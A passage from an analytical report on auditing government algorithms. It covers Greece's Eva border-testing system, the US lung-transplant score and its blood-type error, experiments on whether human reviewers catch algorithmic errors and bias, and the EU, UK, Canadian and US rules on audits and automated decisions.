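Only one in eleven low-risk travellers got a test, so the single positive among them represents about 11 infections. Random testing of 17% of all arrivals would find 17% of the 21 infections, or 3.6, so targeted testing finds 2.8 times as many. If that person had tested negative, the ratio would be 5.3, and with two low-risk positives it would be 2.0. Pooling many days makes the ratio much steadier, but it still depends most on the groups the system tested least.

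### Auditing a system that keeps changing

The same weakness affects any audit of a system that learns from its own choices, because the system gets outcomes only for the people it selects. If Eva underestimated a country's infection rate, it would test few travellers from there and find few infections, which would seem to confirm the low estimate.

The version an auditor wants to examine may also no longer exist. Eva discarded tests older than two weeks and recalculated its estimates daily. To explain why a traveller from Madrid got a test on a particular Monday, an auditor would need that morning's estimates, the list of tests still awaiting results and the number of tests available at the arrival airport.

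One remedy is to reserve some tests for travellers chosen at random, as an auditor might sample South Africa's grant decisions. Eva's exploration tests could not serve this purpose because the software chose where to send them. Reserving 5% of the daily tests would have provided 270 random tests a day. Random testing found a little over half as many infections per test as Eva did, so this would have reduced the infections caught in the peak months by at most about 2%. Over two weeks, the 3,780 random tests would have found about eight infections, give or take five, which is too few to assess any one country but enough to show whether Eva was missing most of the infections.

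Amsterdam needed a fixed copy of its code and data for each test of its model. An agency running a system like Eva needs a new copy every day, along with each group's probability of being tested. Auditors need these probabilities for the kind of reweighting in the table. If a group had no chance of being tested, no calculation can recover what the system missed in that group.

People should set limits that the software cannot change as it learns, such as a minimum number of tests for every group. Eva could have used age and gender to define groups, but the data never led it to do so. If officials consider it unacceptable to single out travellers by gender, they should prohibit it before launch rather than rely on the data to make it unnecessary.

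Officials also need a rule for when to stop targeting tests. They might return to random testing if laboratories took more than two days to return results, or if for a fortnight targeted tests found no more infections per 1,000 than the tests reserved for random selection. Eva stopped when the tourist season ended and Greece went back into lockdown.

These remedies are easier to accept for tests than for payments. An unnecessary swab takes a little of a traveller's time, but an agency that withheld benefits from random people to see how they coped would do serious harm. A benefits agency could still choose files to check at random, provided it kept paying people during the checks.

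### A published score for each donor lung

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for allocating donor organs in the United States. On 9 March 2023 it began ranking lung transplant candidates by a score out of 100. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency responsible for the network, lists the score's weights in its *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*.

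| What earns points | Before May 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Blood type, antibodies or height that make matching hard | 15 | 14.2 |
| Being a child or a past organ donor | 25 | 23.6 |
| Closeness to the donor hospital and ease of transport | 10 | 15 |

Patients with shorter expected survival on the waiting list get more points, as do those likely to live longer after a transplant. Both are statistical predictions, but fixed rules convert them into points and combine the points into a score. Software recalculates the ranking for every donor because each patient's distance to the donor changes. Like the priority category in Australian home care, the score affects how long people wait, but its weights are public.

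### How type O patients lost out

Patients with blood type O can generally receive lungs only from type O donors, while type O lungs can go to patients of any blood type. The previous system sorted patients into groups, such as those with the donor's exact blood type within 250 nautical miles, and ranked them within each group. The new score replaced these groups with points for blood type. A type O patient got 0.455 points, a type A patient 0.0455 and a type AB patient none, so differences in urgency or distance could easily outweigh blood type.

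Weiss, Weibel and Mupfudze (2023), in *Lung Continuous Distribution Three Month Monitoring Report*, compared transplants in the three months before and after the launch.

| Patient's blood type | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 266 | 365 |
| AB | 22 | 39 |
| B | 76 | 99 |
| O | 308 | 276 |
| Total | 672 | 779 |

Type O patients' share of transplants fell from 46% to 35%, although the committee that designed the policy had seen simulations predicting that they would receive more. OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023) explains that the simulation had allowed transplants between incompatible blood types, so type O patients could receive type A lungs and had far more chances of a transplant than in reality.

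The live software kept the network's long-standing rules for screening out organs of an incompatible blood type, according to the proposal that OPTN (2023) published for public comment. An auditor who compared the software with the written policy would have found no fault. The mistake was in the simulation that the committee had relied on to choose those weights. Someone could have found it before launch by counting the simulated transplants with incompatible blood types, which should have been close to zero.

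Doctors can ask a review board to raise an individual patient's score, which works as an override. They made 179 requests in the first three months. Only nine concerned biological disadvantages, the category that includes blood type, perhaps because the pattern was visible only in national data.

### Seventy-six days to change the weights

The monitoring report came out on 13 July. OPTN (2023) says the committee asked for a fast timetable because type O transplants had fallen, although the model had predicted a rise. The public could comment from 24 August to 7 September, and the board approved new points on 22 September. They took effect on 27 September, 76 days after the report and 202 days after the launch.

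The corrected weights gave type O patients 5 points, type B patients 2.24 and type A patients 0.30. Suppose a type O donor becomes available, and a type A patient leads a type O patient by 2 points before blood type is counted. The type A patient would have stayed ahead by about 1.6 points under the first weights, but the type O patient leads by about 2.7 under the corrected ones.

*Lung Continuous Distribution* (Weiss and Weibel, 2024) compared three 90-day periods. It reported transplant rates per 100 patient-years, equivalent to 100 patients each waiting for a year.

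| | Before launch | First weights | Corrected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type O lungs given to type O patients | 86% | 77% | 89% |
| Transplants for type O patients | 306 | 320 | 357 |
| Transplant rate, type O | 255 | 216 | 243 |
| Transplant rate, type A | 329 | 422 | 452 |

HRSA's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* highlights an 11.6% rise in transplants for these patients, from 320 to 357. That figure overstates the correction's effect, because monthly transplants for type O patients had already risen from 85 in April to 114 just before the new points took effect. Better evidence that the correction worked is that type O lungs started going to type O patients again. These patients' transplant rate was still slightly lower than before the launch, but the difference could be due to chance.

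The policy as a whole seems to have helped patients. HRSA's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent* reports that after a year the overall transplant rate was up 16%, and the rate at which people died waiting or became too sick for surgery was down 29%.

### Choosing the measures before launch

Before the launch, the network chose what to monitor and scheduled reports after three months, six months and then every year for three years. The key measures were deaths before and after transplant, differences in those deaths between patients, and the distance between hospitals. Removals from the waiting list because of death or severe illness fell from 52 to 30 in the first three months, and on that result alone the policy would have looked like a success. The plan named age, height and diagnosis among the characteristics to track, but not blood type, which the analysts tabulated anyway.

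Monthly checks could have found the problem sooner. Between 27 March and 26 April, the first full month in Weiss and Weibel's figures, type O patients received 85 of 256 transplants, or 33%. That was almost 13 percentage points below the earlier 46%, a drop larger than the margin of error of about 7 points. The network could have started investigating in late April, 11 weeks before the report.

More frequent checks also produce more false alarms. If analysts compare 20 groups each month at the usual 95% confidence level, about one will look unusual by chance. They could reduce false alarms by choosing a few measures before launch and writing down the predicted value of each and the gap that would trigger an investigation. According to OPTN (2023), in September, six months after the launch, a committee member asked staff to compare the monitoring data with the model's predictions. That comparison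 should have been in the original plan, since a wrong prediction was the first sign that the simulation was faulty.

Pratt's *Error in new lung transplant algorithm harmed sick and dying patients* reports that a group of surgeons asked the network for a further report on how many patients the error had affected. The network replied that its monitoring had worked as intended and that it had disclosed the problems appropriately. When the Chicago Tribune asked how many patients the error had harmed, the network wrote that it could not accurately predict how many would have received a transplant or died under a given policy, according to the article's text on ArcaMax. The network could have published a range, even though nobody can identify each person who missed out. Type O patients had 32 fewer transplants in the first three months than in the three months before. If they had kept their 46%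 share of the larger total, they would have had 81 more than they did. The network also keeps its analyses of the causes of errors confidential so that people will speak candidly. Outsiders can therefore see the weights and the results, but not the full account of how the faulty simulation went undetected.

### When the board overruled its experts

In October 2025 HRSA reported that more organs were going to patients out of ranked order, and that the increase coincided with the new lung policy. Staff override the score when they skip patients on the list. The 2023 monitoring report found that lungs were travelling further and that the typical patient who accepted an offer had moved from 7th to 14th on the list. This may explain why staff skip patients, because working through a longer list takes time and a donor lung remains usable only briefly.

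The board voted on 20 November to give more weight to closeness, and the new weights took effect on 7 May 2026 under an emergency procedure. The public could comment only afterwards, until 3 July. Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026) reports that the committee of lung specialists had voted unanimously against the change, and warns that early modelling pointed to more deaths among patients who are hard to match. HRSA expects shorter journeys and better compliance with the ranking, but acknowledges that the change will not stop all out-of-order allocation.

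Under the emergency procedure, the new weights took effect 168 days after the vote. That was more than twice as long as the whole 2023 correction took, including two weeks of public comment. The board could have collected comments while programmers prepared the change, so lack of time was a weak reason to postpone them.

Neeraj Sinha, commenting on HRSA's page, defended the change because the medical factors keep the same weights relative to one another. They do, but they lose weight relative to distance. The full points for blood type used to be worth half the maximum for closeness and are now worth less than a third. A type O patient who lives far from most donors therefore loses more than the cut from 5 points to 4.7 suggests.

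Okada (2026), in *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation*, models a similar conflict between regions. Sharing organs more widely wastes fewer of them, but a rule that treats all patients equally can take so many organs from regions with plenty of donors that those regions end up worse off. Okada proposes a way to calculate priorities that share the gains while leaving every region at least about as well off as before. However, the model assumes that compatibility is equally likely for all patients, so anyone using it to set lung priorities would first need to add blood types.

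### Who may change the priorities

| | Eva | Lung score |
|---|---|---|
| What changes automatically | Infection estimates and test numbers, daily | Patients' ranking, for each donor |
| What people set | The method and the aim of finding infections | The weights |
| Time to respond to a problem | One or two days after a test | 76 days after the first report |
| Who could follow it | Officials, on dashboards | Anyone, in published weights and reports |

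Eva could respond quickly because a laboratory result shows whether a traveller was infected. How many points a blood type should earn depends on how to balance one group's chances against another's, which no laboratory test can settle. An adaptive system designed to maximise the number of lung transplants would have recorded a 16% increase in the first three months and kept giving type O lungs to patients with other blood types. Software is better suited to updating factual estimates, such as infection rates or expected survival, while people vote on the weights. People would still need to monitor the effects on each group, because a new survival estimate can reorder the list as much as a new weight can.

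*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) is partly about how to measure those effects. It compares two ways to ration public services. Under strict ranking, the agency serves everyone in the top category before moving to the next. Under the other, it reserves a share of places for each category. The lung score uses weights, but it is still a ranking, because each organ is offered to patients in order of their scores.

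Moon and Guha illustrate the difference with data on people in homeless shelters in a large North American city. If families had priority over single adults and the city had housing for 5% of people in shelters, 5.5% of refugee claimants would get a place, compared with 4.4% of everyone else. Refugee claimants do better because a larger share of them are in families. The gap is 1.1 percentage points, but it makes them about 26% more likely to get housing. Reserving 70% of places for families and 30% for single adults would reduce that relative advantage to 13%. Moon and Guha argue that officials may look at the small difference in percentage points, while people competing for a place experience the ratio between the two groups' chances.

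A smaller ratio is not always fairer, because reserved places would go to some single adults while families with children were still waiting. The 70/30 split is also arbitrary. But the ratio is useful because a group's own rate can improve while the group remains far behind another, as happened with donor lungs. Before the launch, type O patients received transplants at 77% of the rate for type A patients. Under the first weights this fell to 51%, and in the three months after the correction it recovered only to 54%, because type A patients' rate had risen too.

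## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch errors and bias

Doctors who asked for a higher lung score could not see a national pattern from one patient's case. Experiments also raise doubt about whether people who review software results catch even the errors in front of them.

### What 41 policies ask of people

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. He sorted them by what they require of people, then compared each requirement with research on how people use algorithms.

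| What the policy requires | Policies | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Limits or safeguards on decisions made "solely" by software | 20 | An agency can comply by having someone approve every result unread |
| A person keeps discretion over the decision | 14 | People are bad at judging which results to change |
| Human involvement must be "meaningful" | 7 | No policy defines the word, and its usual ingredients rarely help |

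Those ingredients are the power to override, an understanding of how the algorithm works, and attention to all the relevant information. Green cites studies in which explanations, which should help with understanding, made people trust wrong recommendations more. EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for invented patients. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, readable explanation.

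Automation bias can make a reviewer overlook a problem because the software raised no alert, or follow a wrong result despite evidence against it. Green says training reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. He also thinks the reviewer's task is unreasonable, because agencies often adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes.

Green's other main objection is that a human reviewer gives leaders and suppliers an excuse for using a bad tool and someone else to blame when it fails. For example, when Detroit police arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, even though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green finds similar reasoning in a Wisconsin court case about risk scores in sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to make the scores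 safe, and upheld a man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it has to be reliable.

He proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it. They would have to show that it suits the decision, that it is accurate and fair, and that people can oversee it in the way the agency intends. The evidence would come from experiments with members of the public and then with practitioners, and from monitoring after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

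The proposal puts the burden of proof on the agency, which is reasonable given how often the earlier cases relied on untested human checks. But it assumes that laboratory experiments are a good guide to what officials do at work.

### Professionals who ignored good advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports an experiment from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each participant made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan.

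The applicants were real people. Earlier that year, 528 members of the public had added up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers trained models on the results. A "generic" model used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, and it favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality. About a third of the professionals saw the generic model's grades, a third saw the fair model's, and a third chose without help. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

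The professionals followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They did not follow the fair model more than the generic one, although the researchers had told them that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate. The table uses the average results from the longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025).

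| | Lending: units repaid per 100 lent | Hiring: correct sums |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Generic model, actual choices | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Generic model, if always followed | 119.8 | 64.8 |
| Fair model, actual choices | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Fair model, if always followed | 114.9 | 61.2 |

Without a model, the professionals did no better than picking at random, and having one did not significantly improve their choices. The "if always followed" rows probably overstate the models' performance, because the researchers trained the models on the same 528 people the professionals judged, and models usually do worse on people outside their training data.

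The models still affected who got chosen. Professionals working without a model favoured women over men, and this preference disappeared with the fair model. The conference paper and the longer report's summary find a bias against women when professionals used the generic model, while the report's detailed analysis describes only a weaker bias against men. Both publications find that the generic model made people choose Italians less often. Reviewers can therefore pass on some of a model's bias even while rejecting much of its advice. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with a model as without one.

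Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Either can defeat human oversight, since ignoring a fair model does as little good as accepting everything from an unfair one. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the model, and that they could not judge it or themselves without learning how their decisions turned out. They tended to put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, so an agency that rewards savings cannot count on its reviewers to resist an unfair tool that saves money.

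### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Reviewers may also follow or reject advice depending on whom it concerns. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. In three experiments with between 605 and 1,345 participants, they showed people a prediction of a teacher's performance alongside evidence that contradicted it. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, while others believed it came from a human expert.

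Participants did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. In the second experiment they also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance, whether from an algorithm or an expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority.

The 1,345 participants in the third experiment were civil servants, and they showed no selective adherence. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* suggests in its abstract that they may have been unusually alert to bias because the experiment took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. If so, the effect could return as the scandal fades from memory. Civil servants might also behave differently from the public, which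 the experiment cannot rule out because it did not test the same officials before the scandal.

Reviewers can also filter recommendations through their professional judgement. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, gave Dutch police officers a mock predictive policing system and found that they trusted its recommendations when these agreed with what they already thought. Such reviewers correct the software only where their mistakes differ from its own, so their review does not help a group whose needs both underestimate.

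Green's earlier experiments with the computer scientist Yiling Chen used risk scores from American criminal justice. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), more than 500 people recruited online predicted whether defendants would break the terms of pretrial release. Those who saw the score predicted less accurately than the score alone, and could not tell how accurate they or the score had been. The score also affected their predictions unequally, raising predicted risk for Black defendants and lowering it for white ones.

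Their 2021 experiment, with 2,140 members of the public, is closer to the work of a benefits office because half of it concerned government loans. Seeing a risk score made participants more cautious, which reduced the aid they approved by 8.3%. In the half about pretrial release, the score made people more sensitive to risk and widened the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. An audit of prediction errors would miss these effects, because a reviewer who sees a score for risk but not for need may give risk too much weight even if every score is accurate.

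### Screeners who noticed wrong scores

The best evidence in favour of human reviewers comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where staff on a child welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate. Since 2016 they have seen a score from a learned model that predicts how likely the county is to remove the child from home within two years.

For a time, a software fault fed some wrong inputs to the model, so the screeners saw wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova calculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. The screeners had changed their behaviour after the tool was introduced, so they were not simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

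*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of the county's decisions and drew on interviews with staff. The gap between the shares of Black and white children the county investigated would have been 20% if it had followed the algorithm alone, but was 9% with the screeners' decisions. Staff said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for things the algorithm handled badly.

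A smaller racial gap does not prove that the decisions were better, as Amsterdam's four fairness measures showed. The screeners could have narrowed the gap by leaving some Black children in danger or by investigating white families needlessly. The study's findings on accuracy were less clear than those on disparity. Still, the screeners narrowed the racial gap when using risk scores, the opposite of what Green and Chen's participants had done.

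The screeners had information that the laboratory participants lacked. They knew what the caller had alleged and could look up the family's records, so a low score for a family with a long history of reports would look odd. The Joint Research Centre's professionals saw only the six facts about each applicant that the generic model also used. The researchers did this to make the comparison fair, but it meant the professionals could add only a different opinion about the same facts. The screeners also did the work every day, had colleagues to consult, and could learn over months where the tool tended to go wrong.

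Experience and responsibility do not by themselves ensure that reviewers catch errors and bias. American judges have both, yet Green cites evidence from several jurisdictions that they often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. In London, police officers overseeing live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

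These differences may depend partly on the kind of error. A screener can notice that a score was calculated from the wrong records because it conflicts with information they can read. To improve on a correctly calculated score, however, a judge has to predict a stranger's future better than the model does. People should therefore be more useful for catching false inputs, which affect both rule-based systems and learned models, than for improving a learned model's predictions. The Australian dispute over home-care overrides concerns the harder cases, in which all the inputs are correct.

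### From the laboratory to the office

Laboratory participants have little at stake. The banking professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment earned an average of €4.40 from their choices, while a wrong decision by a benefits official can leave a claimant unable to pay the rent. But the official usually does not bear that loss, so higher stakes will not necessarily make the official more careful.

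Time pressure probably makes reviewers perform worse in real offices than in laboratories. The professionals said they cared more about being correct than about being fast, but in Robodebt, targets for the number of debt notices encouraged speed over accuracy. The EDPS cites aviation research in which time pressure made automation bias worse.

Expertise offers limited protection against wrong AI suggestions. EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among radiologists at every level of experience. Showing reviewers real examples of the system's failures during training can reduce this bias towards the AI's suggestions, so an agency would do better to teach from its own system's past mistakes than from a general course on AI.

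The largest difference between experiments and real work may be what happens to a reviewer who disagrees with the system. Participants in experiments don't have managers who discourage overrides, as some Polish employment advisers did. An external audit of VioGén, which assesses the risk of domestic violence in Spain, found that police officers followed its rating in 95% of cases, compared with 55% in the hiring and lending experiment. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but unlike experimental participants, officers who fear blame for lowering a risk rating have a reason to accept it.

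Interviews with front-line staff are more encouraging. Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, found that most staff combined an algorithm's advice with their own judgement, some ignored it and few deferred to it. However, according to Green, people who defer to software often don't realise they are doing so, and interviews cannot detect this. Records of officials' decisions would be better evidence.

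The experiments are more useful for finding ways that oversight can fail than for predicting how often it will fail in a particular office, which an agency has to measure for itself.

### When disagreement needs a written reason

In one Dutch city, a tool called Avola applies fixed rules to recommend whether someone qualifies for welfare, and a caseworker decides. Quality assurance staff check whether departures from the recommendation are justified, according to *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026). This routine check could discourage caseworkers from overriding the tool.

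A participant from a civil society organisation suggested that caseworkers who are short of time might accept a recommendation to avoid writing a justification for rejecting it. This is plausible, because if each justification takes 20 minutes, a caseworker who disagrees three times a day spends an hour writing them. But nobody measured the effect, and none of the study's eight participants was a caseworker. They came from the municipality, the ombudsman's office and civil society.

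In Allegheny, by contrast, screeners departed from wrong scores even when they needed approval to do so. Having to give reasons may also prevent careless or prejudiced overrides. The city could test the effect of requiring reasons by asking caseworkers for a short one in every case where they disagreed and in a random selection of cases where they agreed. Caseworkers could then no longer be sure of avoiding the paperwork by agreeing, and the quality staff would see both kinds of decision.

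They would also need to know how often Avola is wrong. The city's fundamental rights assessment dismissed Avola's errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". Caseworkers may readily believe this because the software applies the law, but de Troya and colleagues describe how a caseworker who trusts the tool could overlook an out-of-date record and refuse someone who qualifies. Unless an agency counts the tool's errors, it cannot tell whether its caseworkers disagree with the tool too often or too rarely.

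### Two offices that override 2% of results

The override rate is the easiest measure of reviewers to collect, but it is not very informative by itself. Two offices could each check 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and override 20 of them, even if one has good software and a reviewer who reads the files, while the other has poor software and a reviewer who changes an occasional result at random to look busy.

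| | Attentive reviewer | Idle reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Software's errors | 25 | 150 |
| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Overrides that correct an error | 18 | 3 |
| Overrides that create an error | 2 | 17 |
| Errors left after review | 9 | 164 |

Both offices have an override rate of 2%. The attentive reviewer corrects 72% of the software's errors, while the idle reviewer corrects 2% and introduces more errors than they correct.

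A minimum override rate would not help. Green notes that some official guidance treats near-constant agreement with the software as a sign that a decision is really automated. Such agreement is a good reason to investigate, but the attentive reviewer could reach a 10% override target only by changing at least 75 correct results. Green argues that if software is so unreliable that people must override it constantly, the agency should repair it or stop using it.

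### Measuring reviewers at work

To tell the two offices apart, an agency needs to check the cases the reviewer accepted as well as those the reviewer changed. Experienced officials could decide all 20 overridden cases again, and a random sample of 200 of the 980 accepted ones. They should not see the software's result or the reviewer's decision, since either could influence them. They would probably find one or two errors in the attentive reviewer's sample and about 30 in the idle reviewer's.

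This works best where the law gives a clear answer, such as whether a deposit counts as income. For a learned model's predictions, the agency would need to compare outcomes across many overridden and accepted cases, and it may never learn what would have happened after a different decision.

Planting errors is a faster way to find out whether reviewers catch them. Airport security uses software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS suggests the same approach for officials who oversee automated decisions. A benefits agency could insert invented files with errors, such as a salary from a job that ended last year. The fault in Allegheny tested reviewers in a similar way by accident, but the cases involved real families and nobody had been warned.

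If a reviewer catches 36 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 72%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The planted errors need to resemble the software's real mistakes, because a reviewer who spots a birth date in the future may still miss an outdated salary. They should also be rare, because reviewers who expect an error in every tenth file will read more carefully than usual. The agency must be able to stop any planted case before it produces a real payment or letter.

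Time per case is mainly useful for identifying reviews that are too short to be thorough. If a file takes at least four minutes to read and a reviewer typically spends 40 seconds on each approval, that reviewer cannot be checking everything. A longer time is weak evidence of careful review, since the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else. Records of which documents the reviewer opened, and whether they spent longer on files with planted errors, are more informative. If managers turn the average time into a target, reviewers will probably learn to leave files open.

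Agencies can also ask officials to record their own decision before they see the software's. The British officials who check benefit advances do not see the risk score at all. For cases where staff need to see a result, Green cites evidence that making a preliminary decision can improve how people use it. Agencies could also use these records to count how often the software changed someone's mind, and later check whether the change was for the better. But officials have to do the whole task themselves first, which loses much of the time saving that the software was supposed to provide.

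None of these averages would reveal selective adherence. Suppose software wrongly refuses 100 people born in the country and 100 born abroad, and reviewers correct 60 of the first group's refusals but only 40 of the second's. This leaves 40 people born in the country and 60 born abroad wrongly refused. A bias audit of the software alone would not find this difference. An agency could test for it with pairs of planted files that are identical except for the applicant's name or place of birth, much as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the teacher's background. The two files in each pair should go to different reviewers so that nobody recognises the test.

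## Who can require an audit, and what follows from a bad one

An agency can test how well its reviewers work by planting errors and re-deciding cases, but it has little reason to publish a bad result. Whether outsiders can insist on a test depends on who must test the system, what standard it must meet, who can demand the evidence and what happens if it fails.

| Rules | Who must test | Standard | Who can demand evidence | Sanction |
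|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (benefits rules from December 2027) | The supplier; the public body assesses effects on rights | Accuracy, data quality, human oversight | National regulators, and equality bodies through them | Withdrawal; fines, which each country may limit for public bodies |
| EU data protection law | The public body | Fair and accurate use of data; limits on solely automated decisions | Data protection authorities; individuals, about themselves | Orders; fines, with the same limit |
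| British data protection law | The public body | Similar, with looser limits since February 2026 | The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO); individuals, about themselves | Orders and fines |
| Canada's directive | The department | Duties that rise with the impact level | The Treasury Board; the public can read the assessment | Internal management measures |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | The federal agency | Minimum practices for "high-impact" AI | The White House budget office | Stop using the system, unless an official waives the rule |
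| New York State's 2024 law, as amended | Mainly a duty to disclose | No general standard of accuracy | The state technology office; the public | No fines |
| Australia | No general duty yet | Each programme's own Act | The Ombudsman, the national auditor and courts | Recommendations; courts can set decisions aside |

### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The AI Act has the most detailed rules of the seven, but those for public benefits do not apply yet. Point 5(a) of Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, covers systems that evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits, or that grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. It applies to public authorities and those acting for them, so a charity that ranks its own clients usually falls outside it, as Nowak (2026) notes in *AllotNet*.

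Under Article 14, the supplier must design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its results, and stop it. The public body that uses the system must assign trained staff with the authority to do this. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Before first use, it must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights, as the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains. The assessment sets out who could be harmed, how staff will oversee the system and what the body will do if something goes wrong.

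These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. A system already in use on that date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but one meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that launches a screening model on 1 December 2027 could therefore have 32 months longer to comply than one that launches a day later.

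The exemption also gives agencies a reason to leave a faulty design alone. If Amsterdam had been running its model under these rules and wanted to correct a bias, it would first have had to ask whether the correction was a "significant" change that would make all the duties apply sooner.

One amendment makes bias audits easier by allowing suppliers and public bodies to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias when no other data will do. This could help an agency that cannot test for racial disparities because it does not record race. But the European Union regulation states that this permission does not oblige public bodies that use these systems to run such tests.

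The AI Act exempts research and testing before launch, but not testing in real-world conditions, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The exemption would cover replaying old welfare applications but not a live trial on new applicants.

Most breaches can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but each country decides to what extent it fines its public authorities. Fines are a weak threat to a benefits agency because taxpayers would pay them and the state would receive the money. The regulator can also make an agency withdraw a system, which is more likely to change what managers do. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents about a system through the regulator, which must respond without undue delay.

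### Decisions made "solely" by software

Data protection law already applies, whether or not a system counts as AI. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. A national law may authorise such decisions if it includes safeguards, and benefits agencies usually need such a law to make them.

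In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the German company SCHUFA was making an automated decision when it calculated a credit score, if lenders relied heavily on the score. The same rule could therefore apply to a benefits agency even when an official signs whatever the software produces. According to *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026), a study of legal challenges to algorithms, the court did not decide whether people may test the scoring system.

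The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Britain's version of Article 22, replacing it with Articles 22A to 22D. Most of the Act's remaining data protection changes took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026). Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. People must still be able to learn about a decision, comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

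The stricter rule still applies where a significant decision relies "entirely or partly" on special category data, according to Chambers' *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. That category includes health data but not wages. A Universal Credit award calculated only from earnings would probably come under the looser rule, while one that includes an amount for illness could come under the stricter one. The same software might therefore need different legal safeguards for different claimants.

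The ICO published draft guidance on automated decision-making on 31 March 2026, which Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* calls "relatively dense" because it has to cover so many situations. Stevens & Bolton's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026) describes the regulated decisions as those made entirely by automated means. The Act defines these as decisions without meaningful human involvement, so a signature alone should not take an agency outside the rules. In practice, someone has to prove that the signature was meaningless, and the agency usually holds the evidence.

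### Governments that regulate themselves

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. It covers software that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including software that applies fixed rules. Before launch, the department answers a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, which range from reversible and brief effects at level I to irreversible and perpetual ones at level IV. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. The department publishes its answers and must update them when the system's functions or scope change.

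The directive's weakness is that the department scores the impact of its own software. Suppose software suspends a rent subsidy for three weeks. The department could call the effect short-term and likely to be reversed, which suggests level II, where the software may decide alone. A tenant evicted in the second week would call it level III or IV. An outside reviewer could settle this by checking what happened to tenants after earlier suspensions.

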